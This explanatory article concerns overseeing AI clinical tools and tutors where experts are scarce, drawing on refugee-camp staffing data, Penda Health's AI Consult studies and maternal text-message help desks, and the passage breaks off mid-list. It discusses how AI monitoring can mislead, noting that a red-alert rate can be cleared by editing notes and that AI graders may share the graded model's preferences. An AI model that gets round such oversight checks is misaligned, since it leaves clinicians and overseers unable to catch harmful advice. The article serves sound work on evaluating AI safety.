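# Overseeing AI tutors and medical triage where few experts can check them

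## Who can check an AI's answers where experts are scarce

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. In a well-staffed hospital or school, the overseer is usually someone who could do the job without the machine, such as a physician who reviews a suggested diagnosis or a mathematics teacher who checks a tutoring program's explanation. Health services, aid agencies and schools now use AI in places with few or no such people. Many of the newer tools run on large language models, which are trained on text and can read and write ordinary language. These tools answer pregnant women's questions, advise health workers and teach children. Older tools follow fixed decision trees or read X-rays. Any of these tools can be wrong, and the person who gets the answer often lacks the training to notice.

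In an invented case, a community health worker (a local person with short training who gives basic care and refers patients) visits a woman in a refugee camp who is eight months pregnant. The woman has had a severe headache since morning, and her sight has blurred. The health worker types this into an assistant on her phone and gets a fluent, friendly reply: headaches are common late in pregnancy, and the woman should rest, drink water and go to the clinic if the pain lasts more than two days. A physician would object at once, because the two symptoms together can mean pre-eclampsia, a disorder with high blood pressure that can kill mother and child. The woman needs a blood-pressure reading today. The health worker vaguely remembers something about headaches from her training, but the reply looks like the others she has had from the phone, and most of those were fine.

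### How few experts there are

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, much of the primary care therefore falls to clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to consult. Access to care is also not enough, since 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

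Experts are even scarcer in refugee camps. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, prefers refugees to use the host country's clinics. Where those are too far away, UNHCR's *Health intervention in emergencies* (2025) describes a primary care post in the camp, supported by community health workers, with referral to the nearest national hospital. Partner organisations can run the post until the health ministry takes over. UNHCR's *Primary health care staffing standard* (2025) gives the recommended minimums: one doctor for fewer than 25,000 people, one clinical officer and one nurse for outpatients for fewer than 10,000, and one or two community health workers per 1,000. A camp that only just meets the standard for doctors has 0.04 per 1,000 people, less than a seventh of the sub-Saharan average and about a hundredth of the OECD average, though the comparison is loose because the regional averages include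 hospital doctors. Real camps may also fall short of the recommended minimums.

For schools, there are actual counts of qualified teachers, but they are patchy. *The Unbreakable Promise*, UNHCR's yearly education report (Chavez Villegas, 2025), found that an average of 64% of the teachers who work with refugee pupils had the minimum required qualifications in the 21 countries that reported. It also gives the number of refugee primary pupils per qualified teacher, which shows the shortage better than ordinary class sizes do.

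| Country | Primary teachers | Qualified teachers | Pupils per teacher | Pupils per qualified teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 668 | 622 | 39 | 42 |
| Uganda | 6,290 | 4,902 | 53 | 67 |
| Ethiopia | 1,930 | 700 | 54 | 148 |
| Kenya | 1,391 | 491 | 86 | 244 |
| South Sudan | 760 | 229 | 81 | 269 |
| Sudan | 891 | 173 | 57 | 293 |

The shortage varies widely, and Niger reported 16 pupils per qualified teacher. A teaching qualification also does not make someone an expert reviewer, a person trained well enough in the subject to tell whether an AI's answer is right. For example, a qualified primary teacher may have a weak grasp of fractions.

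These counts describe the 2024 school year, before the deepest aid cuts. UNHCR's *Education* (2026) reports that the agency's education spending fell by 28% in 2025, to $141 million against a budgeted need of $455 million. UNHCR found that primary schools in Uganda's refugee settlements were short of 3,268 teachers. Pupils cannot make up for this shortage themselves. Two in three young refugees reach primary school without the basic learning that prepares them for a classroom, according to UNHCR findings in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), and 5.8 million of the 13.1 million school-age refugees are not in school at all.

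### Four conditions of meaningful oversight

Oversight of an AI system is meaningful when the supervisor has the information, competence, time and authority to correct or stop the system. An agency can name a supervisor who doesn't meet these conditions. The health worker with the phone partly meets some of them.

She can see the woman, which gives her some information the software lacks. But she does not know what the reply is based on, whether the blurred sight affected it, or how often the software has been wrong about pregnant women who write in her language. A blood-pressure cuff would probably help her more than a longer explanation.

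The community health worker lacks the competence to judge the AI's reply, and more training would only partly fix that. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, an assistant for clinical officers, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the software's most serious warning. Agweyu and colleagues report that in 716 of these cases, the panel judged the clinician's decision to follow or disregard the advice unjustified. Haste or a missing drug may explain some of those decisions, so the figure doesn't reflect knowledge alone. But these clinicians had three years of medical training, far more than a community health worker has. A facilitator in a camp school, an adult who runs learning sessions without being a trained teacher, has the same problem. If a tutoring program tells a child that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4, a facilitator who never understood decimals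 may well agree.

Health workers also have little time to check an AI's answers. At the recommended staffing level, each community health worker looks after 500 to 1,000 people. The clinical officer she might phone serves up to 10,000.

The health worker can overrule the assistant only for this one woman. She can ignore its advice and walk the woman to the clinic if her employer allows such referrals and does not reprimand her when the trip turns out to be unnecessary. She cannot switch the assistant off for the other health workers in the camp, who may get the same reply tomorrow. The agency or the developer can, but neither knows that anything went wrong.

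The World Health Organization (WHO) has directed its advice on this technology mainly at governments. In January 2024 it issued guidance on large multi-modal models, which build on text-based language models. It told health care providers to be aware of the risks, above all in low- and middle-income countries, Medical Xpress (2024) reported. WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* gives governments the primary responsibility for setting standards for how these models are developed and deployed. WHO asks them to apply laws, policies and regulations to all such models used in health care, whatever the risk or benefit of a given application. It also asks them to provide or invest in public or not-for-profit computing power and data sets, which developers may use only if they follow ethical principles. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* includes the guidance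 in WHO's current advice. In September 2026 WHO (2026) added recommendations on AI in health research for ethics committees, regulators, funders and others. These would be relevant to a trial of the phone assistant but less useful to a camp that simply starts using one.

Laws and standards can give people the authority to check an AI's answers, and a regulator can require a developer to hand over information, but neither provides a physician in the camp. Where experts are scarce, few people are competent to judge the answers, and those few have little time to do so because they also have the longest queues of patients.

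Some checks need much less competence than a diagnosis does, which partly solves this problem. For example, a health worker can learn in minutes that any pregnant woman with a severe headache or blurred vision must go to the clinic that day, whatever the phone shows, and can apply this rule without knowing what pre-eclampsia is. The rule would have caught the bad reply, but it covers only the dangers its writer foresaw, and a language model can go wrong in other ways.

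### Checking an answer and checking a system

The rule about headaches checks each answer before anyone acts on it, so it can save the woman in the tent. An agency can also check the system as a whole by collecting its answers and having somebody competent read a share of them later. That review comes too late for her, but it may save the next patient if somebody then changes or stops the system.

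Checking every answer also takes far more expert time than checking the system. Suppose the camp's health workers get 400 replies a week from the assistant and a doctor needs three minutes to judge each one. Reading them all takes 20 hours, half a working week for what may be the only doctor. Reading a sample of 40 to check the system takes two hours, and a doctor in another country can do it whenever they have time. So where experts are scarce, checks on single answers mostly have to rely on rules, other software or people with little training, while experts spend their time checking the system.

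The reviewer's choice of measure matters as much as the number of cases she reads. A process measure records what someone did or wrote down, such as whether the treatment in the record follows the guideline. An outcome measure records what happened to the person, such as recovery, death or a test score. Process measures are easy to collect because the records already exist, and they are available quickly, but they can improve while patients do no better. With AI Consult, clinical officers wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, yet Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in how many patients had a treatment failure within 14 days.

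Outcome measures are useful where experts are few because people without medical training can collect them, for example by telephoning a mother to ask whether her child is better. But most patients recover whatever advice they get, and deaths are rare enough that a single clinic may wait years for a pattern. An outcome measure can also be falsely reassuring if it covers the wrong people. Refugee pupils who sat national primary examinations passed at an average rate of 81% in the countries that reported to UNHCR, but few refugee pupils sit them. Chavez Villegas writes that when UNHCR tested 509 pupils in and around Mbera camp in Mauritania, only 10% of those in grade 4 and 25% of those in grade 6 could read and understand a simple story. The two results do not contradict each other, because neither group represents refugee children in general. But a school that judged its AI tutor by exam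 passes alone would have no results for most of its pupils.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Triage, the sorting of people by how urgently they need care, can fail by treating a real emergency as routine (a missed emergency), as with the woman who had the headache, or by treating a routine case as an emergency (a false alarm). Recall is the share of real emergencies that the system flags. The counts below are made-up results for 1,000 messages to a triage assistant.

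| | Real emergency | Routine case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags an emergency | 16 | 49 (false alarms) | 65 |
| System treats it as routine | 4 (missed emergencies) | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system flags 16 of the 20 emergencies, a recall of 80%. Overall accuracy is close to useless when emergencies are rare. This system sorts 947 of the 1,000 messages correctly, or 94.7%, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 98% and miss every emergency.

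Three quarters of the flagged messages (49 of 65) are routine, and each of these false alarms takes up a nurse's time or a seat in the ambulance. A nurse who finds nothing wrong three times out of four may start to take flags less seriously. Flagging more messages generally catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets the system's threshold has to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms.

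The four missed emergencies are among the 935 messages that the system treated as routine. A clinic that reviews only the flagged messages can count false alarms but can't measure recall. For that, somebody also has to read some of the messages treated as routine and check them against a reference standard, which is the best available way of finding the right answer, such as a physician's judgment or a follow-up call.

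### What a small sample can find

How much reading is enough depends on how rare the error is. If a fraction p of all cases contains a certain error, a case drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − p. For n cases drawn independently, the chance that all are free of it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

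If the system makes an error in 1% of cases, the doctor who spends her two hours on 40 records has a 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, chance of seeing it at least once. If the error occurs in 5% of cases, her chance rises to 87%. She would need to check about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the 1% error. In the made-up triage table, 40 messages from the routine pile would include at least one of the four missed emergencies only about 16% of the time.

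A clean sample of 40 is thus decent evidence against a common failure but weak evidence against a rare one. At 40 a week, eight weeks bring 320 cases and a 96% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1% of cases at least once. That holds only if the system stays the same. If the developer updates the model in week five, the count effectively starts again. Drawing more of the 40 from high-risk cases, such as pregnant women and infants, also improves the odds of finding the errors that matter most.

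The formula gives the chance that the sample contains an error, but the reader may not notice it. If she recognises only half of the errors she reads, the chance that she notices one falls from 33% to about 18%. If she cannot recognise the error at all, the chance is zero however many cases she reads.

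## Four studies of one AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Studies of one assistant, AI Consult, show how much a check depends on who reads the advice. Penda Health, a social enterprise, uses the assistant in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's staff read its advice in 99 cases and found none of it unsafe. A panel of outside doctors then found harmful advice in about one record in 13. In two larger studies, clinicians with the tool kept better records than colleagues without it, but neither study showed that their patients did better.

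Penda's clinics stay open around the clock and see more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers see most of these patients, so the question of who can judge the AI's advice arises here too. In other respects Penda is far better equipped than a camp clinic, with laboratories, pharmacies, electronic records and a team that monitors the quality of care.

### How AI Consult works

Penda had tried simpler software first. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Together with other quality work, the trees raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. The trees did little for patients whose problems they didn't cover. In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which uses a large language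 model from OpenAI.

In the first version, a clinician who wanted a second opinion clicked a button and chose among several kinds of feedback. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found from the system's logs that use grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians tended to consult it about difficult cases and skip it when cases looked familiar. This is a poor way to catch errors, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to click the button.

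The second version, from January 2025, has no button. The record system calls the model each time a clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves on. The fields are the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The model receives what the clinician has written so far, without the patient's name, along with instructions that describe Penda's setting, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of good and bad entries. It returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider:

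- Green means no concern and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

The clinician can overrule even a red alert. AI Consult is thus decision support, software that advises a health worker who makes the decision.

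OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed a haemoglobin level of 9.9 and unusually small red cells. The alert flagged that anaemia was missing from the diagnosis, and the clinician added it. Clinical officers can check this sort of advice fairly easily because the blood result is on the same screen, but they have a harder time with advice that depends on knowledge they lack.

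Penda had to work out when alerts should appear and how many to raise. At first it ran the model when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the threshold. A missing temperature or pulse still triggers a red alert. Penda can't directly set the balance between missed problems and false alarms, so it rewords the instructions and changes the examples.

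In early 2025 Penda gave the new version to half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. For the other half it ran the tool in shadow mode, processing their real visits and logging alerts without showing them to anyone who could act on them. This let Penda count the alerts these clinicians would have received.

This made the "left in red" rate much more useful to the managers. The rate is the share of visits in which the last response in at least one category was red. When a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, the model runs again and usually returns yellow or green. A visit stays red if the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it or disagreed with it.

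Showing the alerts made almost no difference in the first month, when the rate was 35–40% among clinicians with the tool and about the same among those without it. Managers could see this only because shadow mode gave them a comparison. In response, they coached clinicians weekly, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and sent each clinician their own rate and rank. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. The share of visits whose first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the tool warned them.

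Korom and colleagues compared the colours with physicians' ratings of the same visits. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment ended in red, 54% where it ended in yellow and 34% where it ended in green. The colour therefore tracked treatment errors, but green is weak reassurance when a third of those treatments contain an error. The colour did not track errors in the choice of tests, where the rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

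Another weakness of the rate is that the same model raises the alert and decides when to clear it. A clinician can turn a visit green by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the note, and a manager who looks only at the rate can't tell which happened.

### What the four checks found

The checks differed in almost every respect, including the version of the tool.

| Check | Version | Who judged | What they judged |
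|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, early in the first version's use | Button | Penda's quality team | 100 cases |
| Record review, visits from July to September 2024 | Button, longest feedback only | 30 Kenyan doctors | 1,469 records |
| Comparison of visits, January to April 2025 | Automatic alerts | 108 physicians, two AI models, patients by telephone | 5,666 visits rated by physicians, about 15,000 patients reached |
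| Randomized trial, April to July 2025 | Automatic alerts | Six Kenyan family physicians, patients by telephone | 9,347 patients, with 2,000 visit notes and 1,000 red alerts |

In an audit, Penda's quality team scored the assistant's advice in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and the remaining case had too little documentation to judge. Korom and colleagues write that the result helped give Penda's leaders the confidence to develop the tool further and offer it more widely.

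**The record review.** Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied the same version of the assistant a few months later in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Penda recruited 30 licensed Kenyan doctors through a public advertisement, and they trained for half a day. One doctor read each record, and a second doctor independently read about a tenth of the records.

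The doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 records, or 7.8%. They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was an unsuitable medicine, followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful advice appeared, fully or partly, in the final record. Penda's quality team then reviewed follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient harmed by it.

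The same doctors had safety concerns about 547 (37%) of the clinicians' own first drafts, so the AI's advice was dangerous much less often than the notes it was meant to improve. The advice helped remove or reduce a risk in 118 visits. But by the study's count, clinicians took up only 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. If they had reliably filtered the AI's suggestions, they would have taken up more of the beneficial advice than the harmful advice.

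Two easier checks, comparing responses with local guidelines and looking at clinicians' own ratings, would have missed most of the harmful responses. The doctors judged 1,455 of the 1,469 responses to be fully or mostly in line with the guidelines, so even if the other 14 were all harmful, at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses passed the guideline check. Obong’o and colleagues found that clinicians rated 31% of the responses between February and October 2024, and that 99.5% of these ratings were a thumbs-up.

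Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who could see the tool's new alerts with clinicians for whom it ran in the background with the alerts hidden. They report 39,849 visits, although the two groups they describe add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians could see the alerts. In visits from March on, after the introductory month, the panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians could see the alerts. It also found 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

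These are relative reductions. The paper also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, a drop of about 7 percentage points. Together, the relative and absolute reductions imply that physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the records. A language model used this way is called an AI grader, though the term usually refers to models that score another AI's answers. The graders could read the records of every visit, and they mostly found larger gains.

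| Reduction in errors | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The gap is widest for history, the part of the record where a longer, tidier note counts most. Korom and colleagues offer a related explanation: clinicians with AI Consult had spent weeks writing notes that would pass a language model's checks, and another language model then graded them. The models all came from the same company and may share preferences.

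The AI graders agreed with physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on whether a history contained an error was 0.26 between two physicians and 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a physician, neither of which is high. For treatment errors, agreement between two physicians was only 0.22. Random disagreement between raters tends to hide a difference between groups and seldom creates one, so it doesn't undermine the finding of fewer errors. The estimate that half of all treatments contain an error is much less reliable. An AI grader can also agree with physicians on most visits and still slightly favour one group, so its scores need correcting against a sample that physicians have read.

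Penda's call centre telephoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 39% of them. Of those treated by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' reports are also biased. Patients who the physicians judged had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% compared with 12.3%), apparently because some patients want an antibiotic and are satisfied when they get one.

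Staff filed 12 safety reports during the comparison, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Penda's reviewers found no case in which its advice had created a new danger. Two of the patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. AI Consult, running in shadow mode, had logged several red alerts that called for a closer look at the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. The other was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. The tool recommended oxygen, but alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw this one. Shadow mode protects patients from untested advice but also withholds good advice, so an agency that uses it needs to decide beforehand whether anyone will read the most serious alerts on the day they occur.

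**The randomized trial.** Agweyu and colleagues ran a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns whole groups to a treatment at random. Each group was one clinical officer and all of that officer's patients. The trial assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians judged each reported event.

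Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77. The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds.

### Why the trial's raw and adjusted results differ

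The raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, while the adjusted figure favours the tool. Both can be correct because the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly over the clinics. In the trial's breakdown, the Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often in clinics where most patients saw a clinician with the tool, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is.

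An invented example with two clinics makes this concrete.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the patients it was used for attended the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. The trial's statistical model did this and also adjusted for differences between clinicians.

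The adjusted result is the better guide, but it rests on few events. There were 196 failures among 103 clinicians, or about two each, which is little data for the model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. These are not 14 separate confirmations, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all the clinics. In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

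### Why the checks disagree about unsafe advice

The audit found no unsafe advice in 99 cases, while the record review found it in 7.8%. This difference is unlikely to be due to luck. If the true rate in the audit had been 7.8%, the chance of 99 clean cases would have been 0.922^99, or about 3 in 10,000.

A difference in what the two groups counted as harm explains more. Suppose Penda's team would have objected only to advice that the outside doctors called a major concern. The doctors gave that rating in 2.5% of the records, and at that rate 99 cases would all be clean about 8% of the time, which is unlikely but plausible. But the audit's written definition of harm was broad and included encouraging unnecessary tests, so if the two groups used different thresholds, the difference was in how they applied the wording.

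The reviewers were also in different positions. Penda's quality team worked for the company that had built the tool and knew what it was supposed to achieve, so the team may have read the tool's advice generously. The team also knew better than most outsiders which tests and medicines Penda's clinics had, so some of its leniency may have been justified. The outside doctors' task was to look for harm, and their form included a direct question about it.

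Agweyu and colleagues raise doubts about their own figure. One doctor accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns. When the researchers went back over the major cases, many looked like matters of judgment, and in most of them the AI had failed to object to a mistake already in the clinician's note rather than proposing a new one. A second opinion that approves the wrong drug still fails the patient, but the distinction matters for how to repair the tool. The AI's failure to object may also explain part of the gap between 58% and 22%, because advice that endorses the clinician's own error will show up in the final record without anyone acting on it, while useful advice usually requires the clinician to change something.

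The software differed too, although both checks concerned the version with the button. The record review covered only the longest form of feedback, which gave several paragraphs on every aspect of the case and made up 15% of all requests, according to Obong'o and colleagues. Longer feedback leaves more room for a bad suggestion. The later version gives shorter advice and has a summary of guidelines in its instructions, so 7.8% doesn't estimate how often today's alerts are harmful.

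The trial comes closer to that. Its six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so, 4.2% in total. They rated 918 mostly or definitely safe. This suggests a lower rate than the record review did, but red alerts are not representative of the tool's advice, because a warning that urges more caution is less likely to hurt someone than general advice on treatment. A review of red alerts also can't find cases in which the tool stayed green when it should not have.

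The same panel judged 716 of the clinicians' responses (71.6%) unjustified. Clinicians disregarded the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses must have come from clinicians who followed it in full or in part. Partial compliance was the most common response, with 573 cases. Most likely, clinicians often followed one piece of sound advice and left out another that the panel considered necessary.

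Differences in who reviewed the cases and how strictly they judged are probably the most important of these explanations, but nobody can separate their effect from the rest because no two groups of reviewers read the same cases. Penda could have tested this with little effort by giving its 99 audited cases to a few of the outside doctors.

### Better notes or better care

In the two larger studies, physicians who read the records saw clear improvement with the tool, but patients' outcomes hardly differed. In the trial, the family physicians read 2,000 visit notes, and the odds that a note recorded an appropriate treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the better decisions in its headline and mentions the lack of effect on patients only below it.

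The tool may improve the notes more than the care. A reviewer who sees only the record cannot know what the clinician missed or did not write down. If an alert prompts a clinician to add that a child is drinking normally, the note improves but the treatment stays the same. In the earlier comparison, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end. The trial also measured some decisions more directly, and Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, prescriptions for malaria or the treatment of high blood pressure. But these groups were small. The antibiotic result, for example, is based on 315 patients.

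*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility directly, with a different tool, in two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. A health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician in the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who had never met the patients read some of the same plans.

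The academic physicians preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests supported the examining physicians' assessment. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases of these conditions they would have detected. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

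This is the best evidence that reviewers of records can see progress where a doctor at the bedside sees none. It does not establish the same for Penda, because the Kano tool was a prototype, and the health workers who used it had less clinical training than Kenyan clinical officers and knew that a physician would treat the patient anyway. At Penda there is at least one sign of a change outside the notes. Patients in the trial spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics when their clinician had the tool, more than the 4 cents that the model cost per patient.

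The researchers suggest several reasons why the trial found no effect on patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Two weeks may also be too short to see the benefit of, say, a correct diagnosis of high blood pressure. Penda's standards were already high. Clinicians in the trial were also free to ignore the tool and had no added incentives to use it, whereas managers had pushed hard for its use during the earlier comparison.

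Clinicians in the control group may also have picked up habits from colleagues with the tool. The trial began four days after the comparison ended, so some control clinicians had probably received alerts themselves for the previous eleven weeks. If clinicians learn from the alerts, as the falling share of first-response reds suggests, the trial partly compared current users with former users.

These replies are reasonable and explain why a real benefit might not show up in the trial, but they aren't evidence of one. The trial makes a large benefit or harm to short-term recovery unlikely, though a modest benefit remains possible.

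The trial provides much less evidence about rare harms. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Two outside academics calculated for the trial team that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial. At its pace of enrolment, enrolling 100,000 patients would have taken more than two years. A clinic that sees 50 patients a day would need over five years, and would have to treat half of them without the tool for comparison. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but they are more reliable in the discussion, where they caution that the absence of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

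### Who paid and who did the reading

Penda carried out the audit itself. Three of the record review's ten authors work at Penda, and two of those three helped set the model answers used to train the outside doctors, but the result was still unflattering. OpenAI funded the comparison of visits, selected the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis, and seven of the study's 18 authors are OpenAI staff. The physicians did not know which visits involved the tool, which limits how much anyone's interests could have shaped their ratings.

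The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a health organisation based in Seattle, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult but did not help design or analyse the trial. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank gave money for the Nigerian study.

All of this checking required people a camp clinic does not have. A doctor would need 73 hours to read the 1,469 records once, even at three minutes each. When Penda advertised for reviewers, 162 people applied. Its quality team could look up any alert among more than 8,000 model responses a day, and its engineers rewrote the software when alerts came too slowly. Its call centre already phoned patients routinely.

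A camp could copy the cheaper parts, such as the "left in red" rate and the follow-up calls. But the rate shows only whether clinicians cleared the model's red warnings, and the calls are hard to interpret because most patients feel better anyway. Thirty doctors found the harmful advice by reading the records.

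## Text-message help desks for pregnant women in South Africa and Kenya

On a text-message help desk for pregnant women, the software's reply often goes straight to the woman, whereas at Penda a clinical officer who has examined the patient reads the AI's advice and decides what to do with it. The help desk's few nurses mostly see the messages that the software picks out for them, so the main thing to check is whether it picks the right ones.

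### South Africa's help desk before AI

South Africa's National Department of Health opened a help desk for patients in August 2014 and linked it to MomConnect, its messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers. Four full-time staff answered the texts, mostly using a set of 114 standard replies.

Researchers later drew 481 English-language messages at random from the 65,768 that arrived between October 2016 and July 2017, and scored the replies. They rated 391 as satisfactory, 80 as suboptimal (unsuitable or incomplete) and 10 as incorrect. So 90 of the 481 replies (18.7%), all written without AI help, were suboptimal or incorrect. The median response time was 4.0 hours, far too long for a woman who is bleeding to wait.

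The researchers also searched all the messages for reports of abuse and found 32 about mistreatment at a health facility and 39 about violence by a partner or relative. The help-desk staff handled these no better than the messages in the random sample. In three cases they directed a woman back to the clinic where she had been mistreated. Counting answered messages would not reveal these problems, so a human help desk needs auditing as much as an automated one does.

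The same researchers tested whether software could sort the messages. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns how often each word occurs under each label, on about 53,000 messages that staff had labelled. On about 12,500 other messages, it matched the staff's label 85.4% of the time, but labelling every message a question would have matched 82.4% of the time. The labels were categories such as question, compliment and complaint, and none marked urgency.

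MomConnect has since moved to WhatsApp and uses a language model to answer questions. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports 85% accuracy in detecting urgent messages and says about 100,000 urgent queries had needed a person by May 2025. By then the system had handled over 600,000 questions, according to a conference abstract, *AI Powered Personalisation at Scale*. If one question in six is urgent, as those counts suggest, a system that never flagged anything would be right about 83% of the time. A system with 85% accuracy could therefore still miss most urgent messages, and Reach Digital Health doesn't report recall, the share of urgent messages the system detects.

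In *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, Zhao and Samey train a model to spot urgent texts for MomConnect. The model receives a message and a list of danger signs that a doctor can inspect, and returns the sign that fits best, a probability and a reason. Real messages are private, so Zhao and Samey trained it on about 12,000 invented ones. A second model removed any invented message that did not clearly match its danger sign. Several of the trained model's mistakes involved ambiguous messages that a human operator would settle with a judgment call. The filter had kept most such messages out of the training data.

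### How PROMPTS handles a message

PROMPTS is a free text-message service that the nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs with public health facilities in Kenya and in parts of Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), it began by accident when clinics in Kenya sent automatic appointment reminders and women replied with questions. Nurses answered the questions individually when there were fewer than 100 a day. The service now receives 15,000 questions a day, and about 700,000 women use it each year.

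A woman joins at a clinic and receives scheduled messages suited to her stage of pregnancy. If she texts a question, the service handles it as follows:

1. Software reads the text, which may be in English, Swahili or Sheng, a Nairobi mix of the two, and judges how urgent it is.
2. If the software flags the text as potentially urgent, as it does with about 7% of messages, the text bypasses the AI and enters a special queue. A nurse can pick it up at once, look at the woman's earlier questions and phone her.
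3. A language model answers common questions automatically.
4. Questions that the model cannot answer with confidence also go to the help desk, but not as emergencies.
5. After each reply, the service asks the woman whether it has answered her question.

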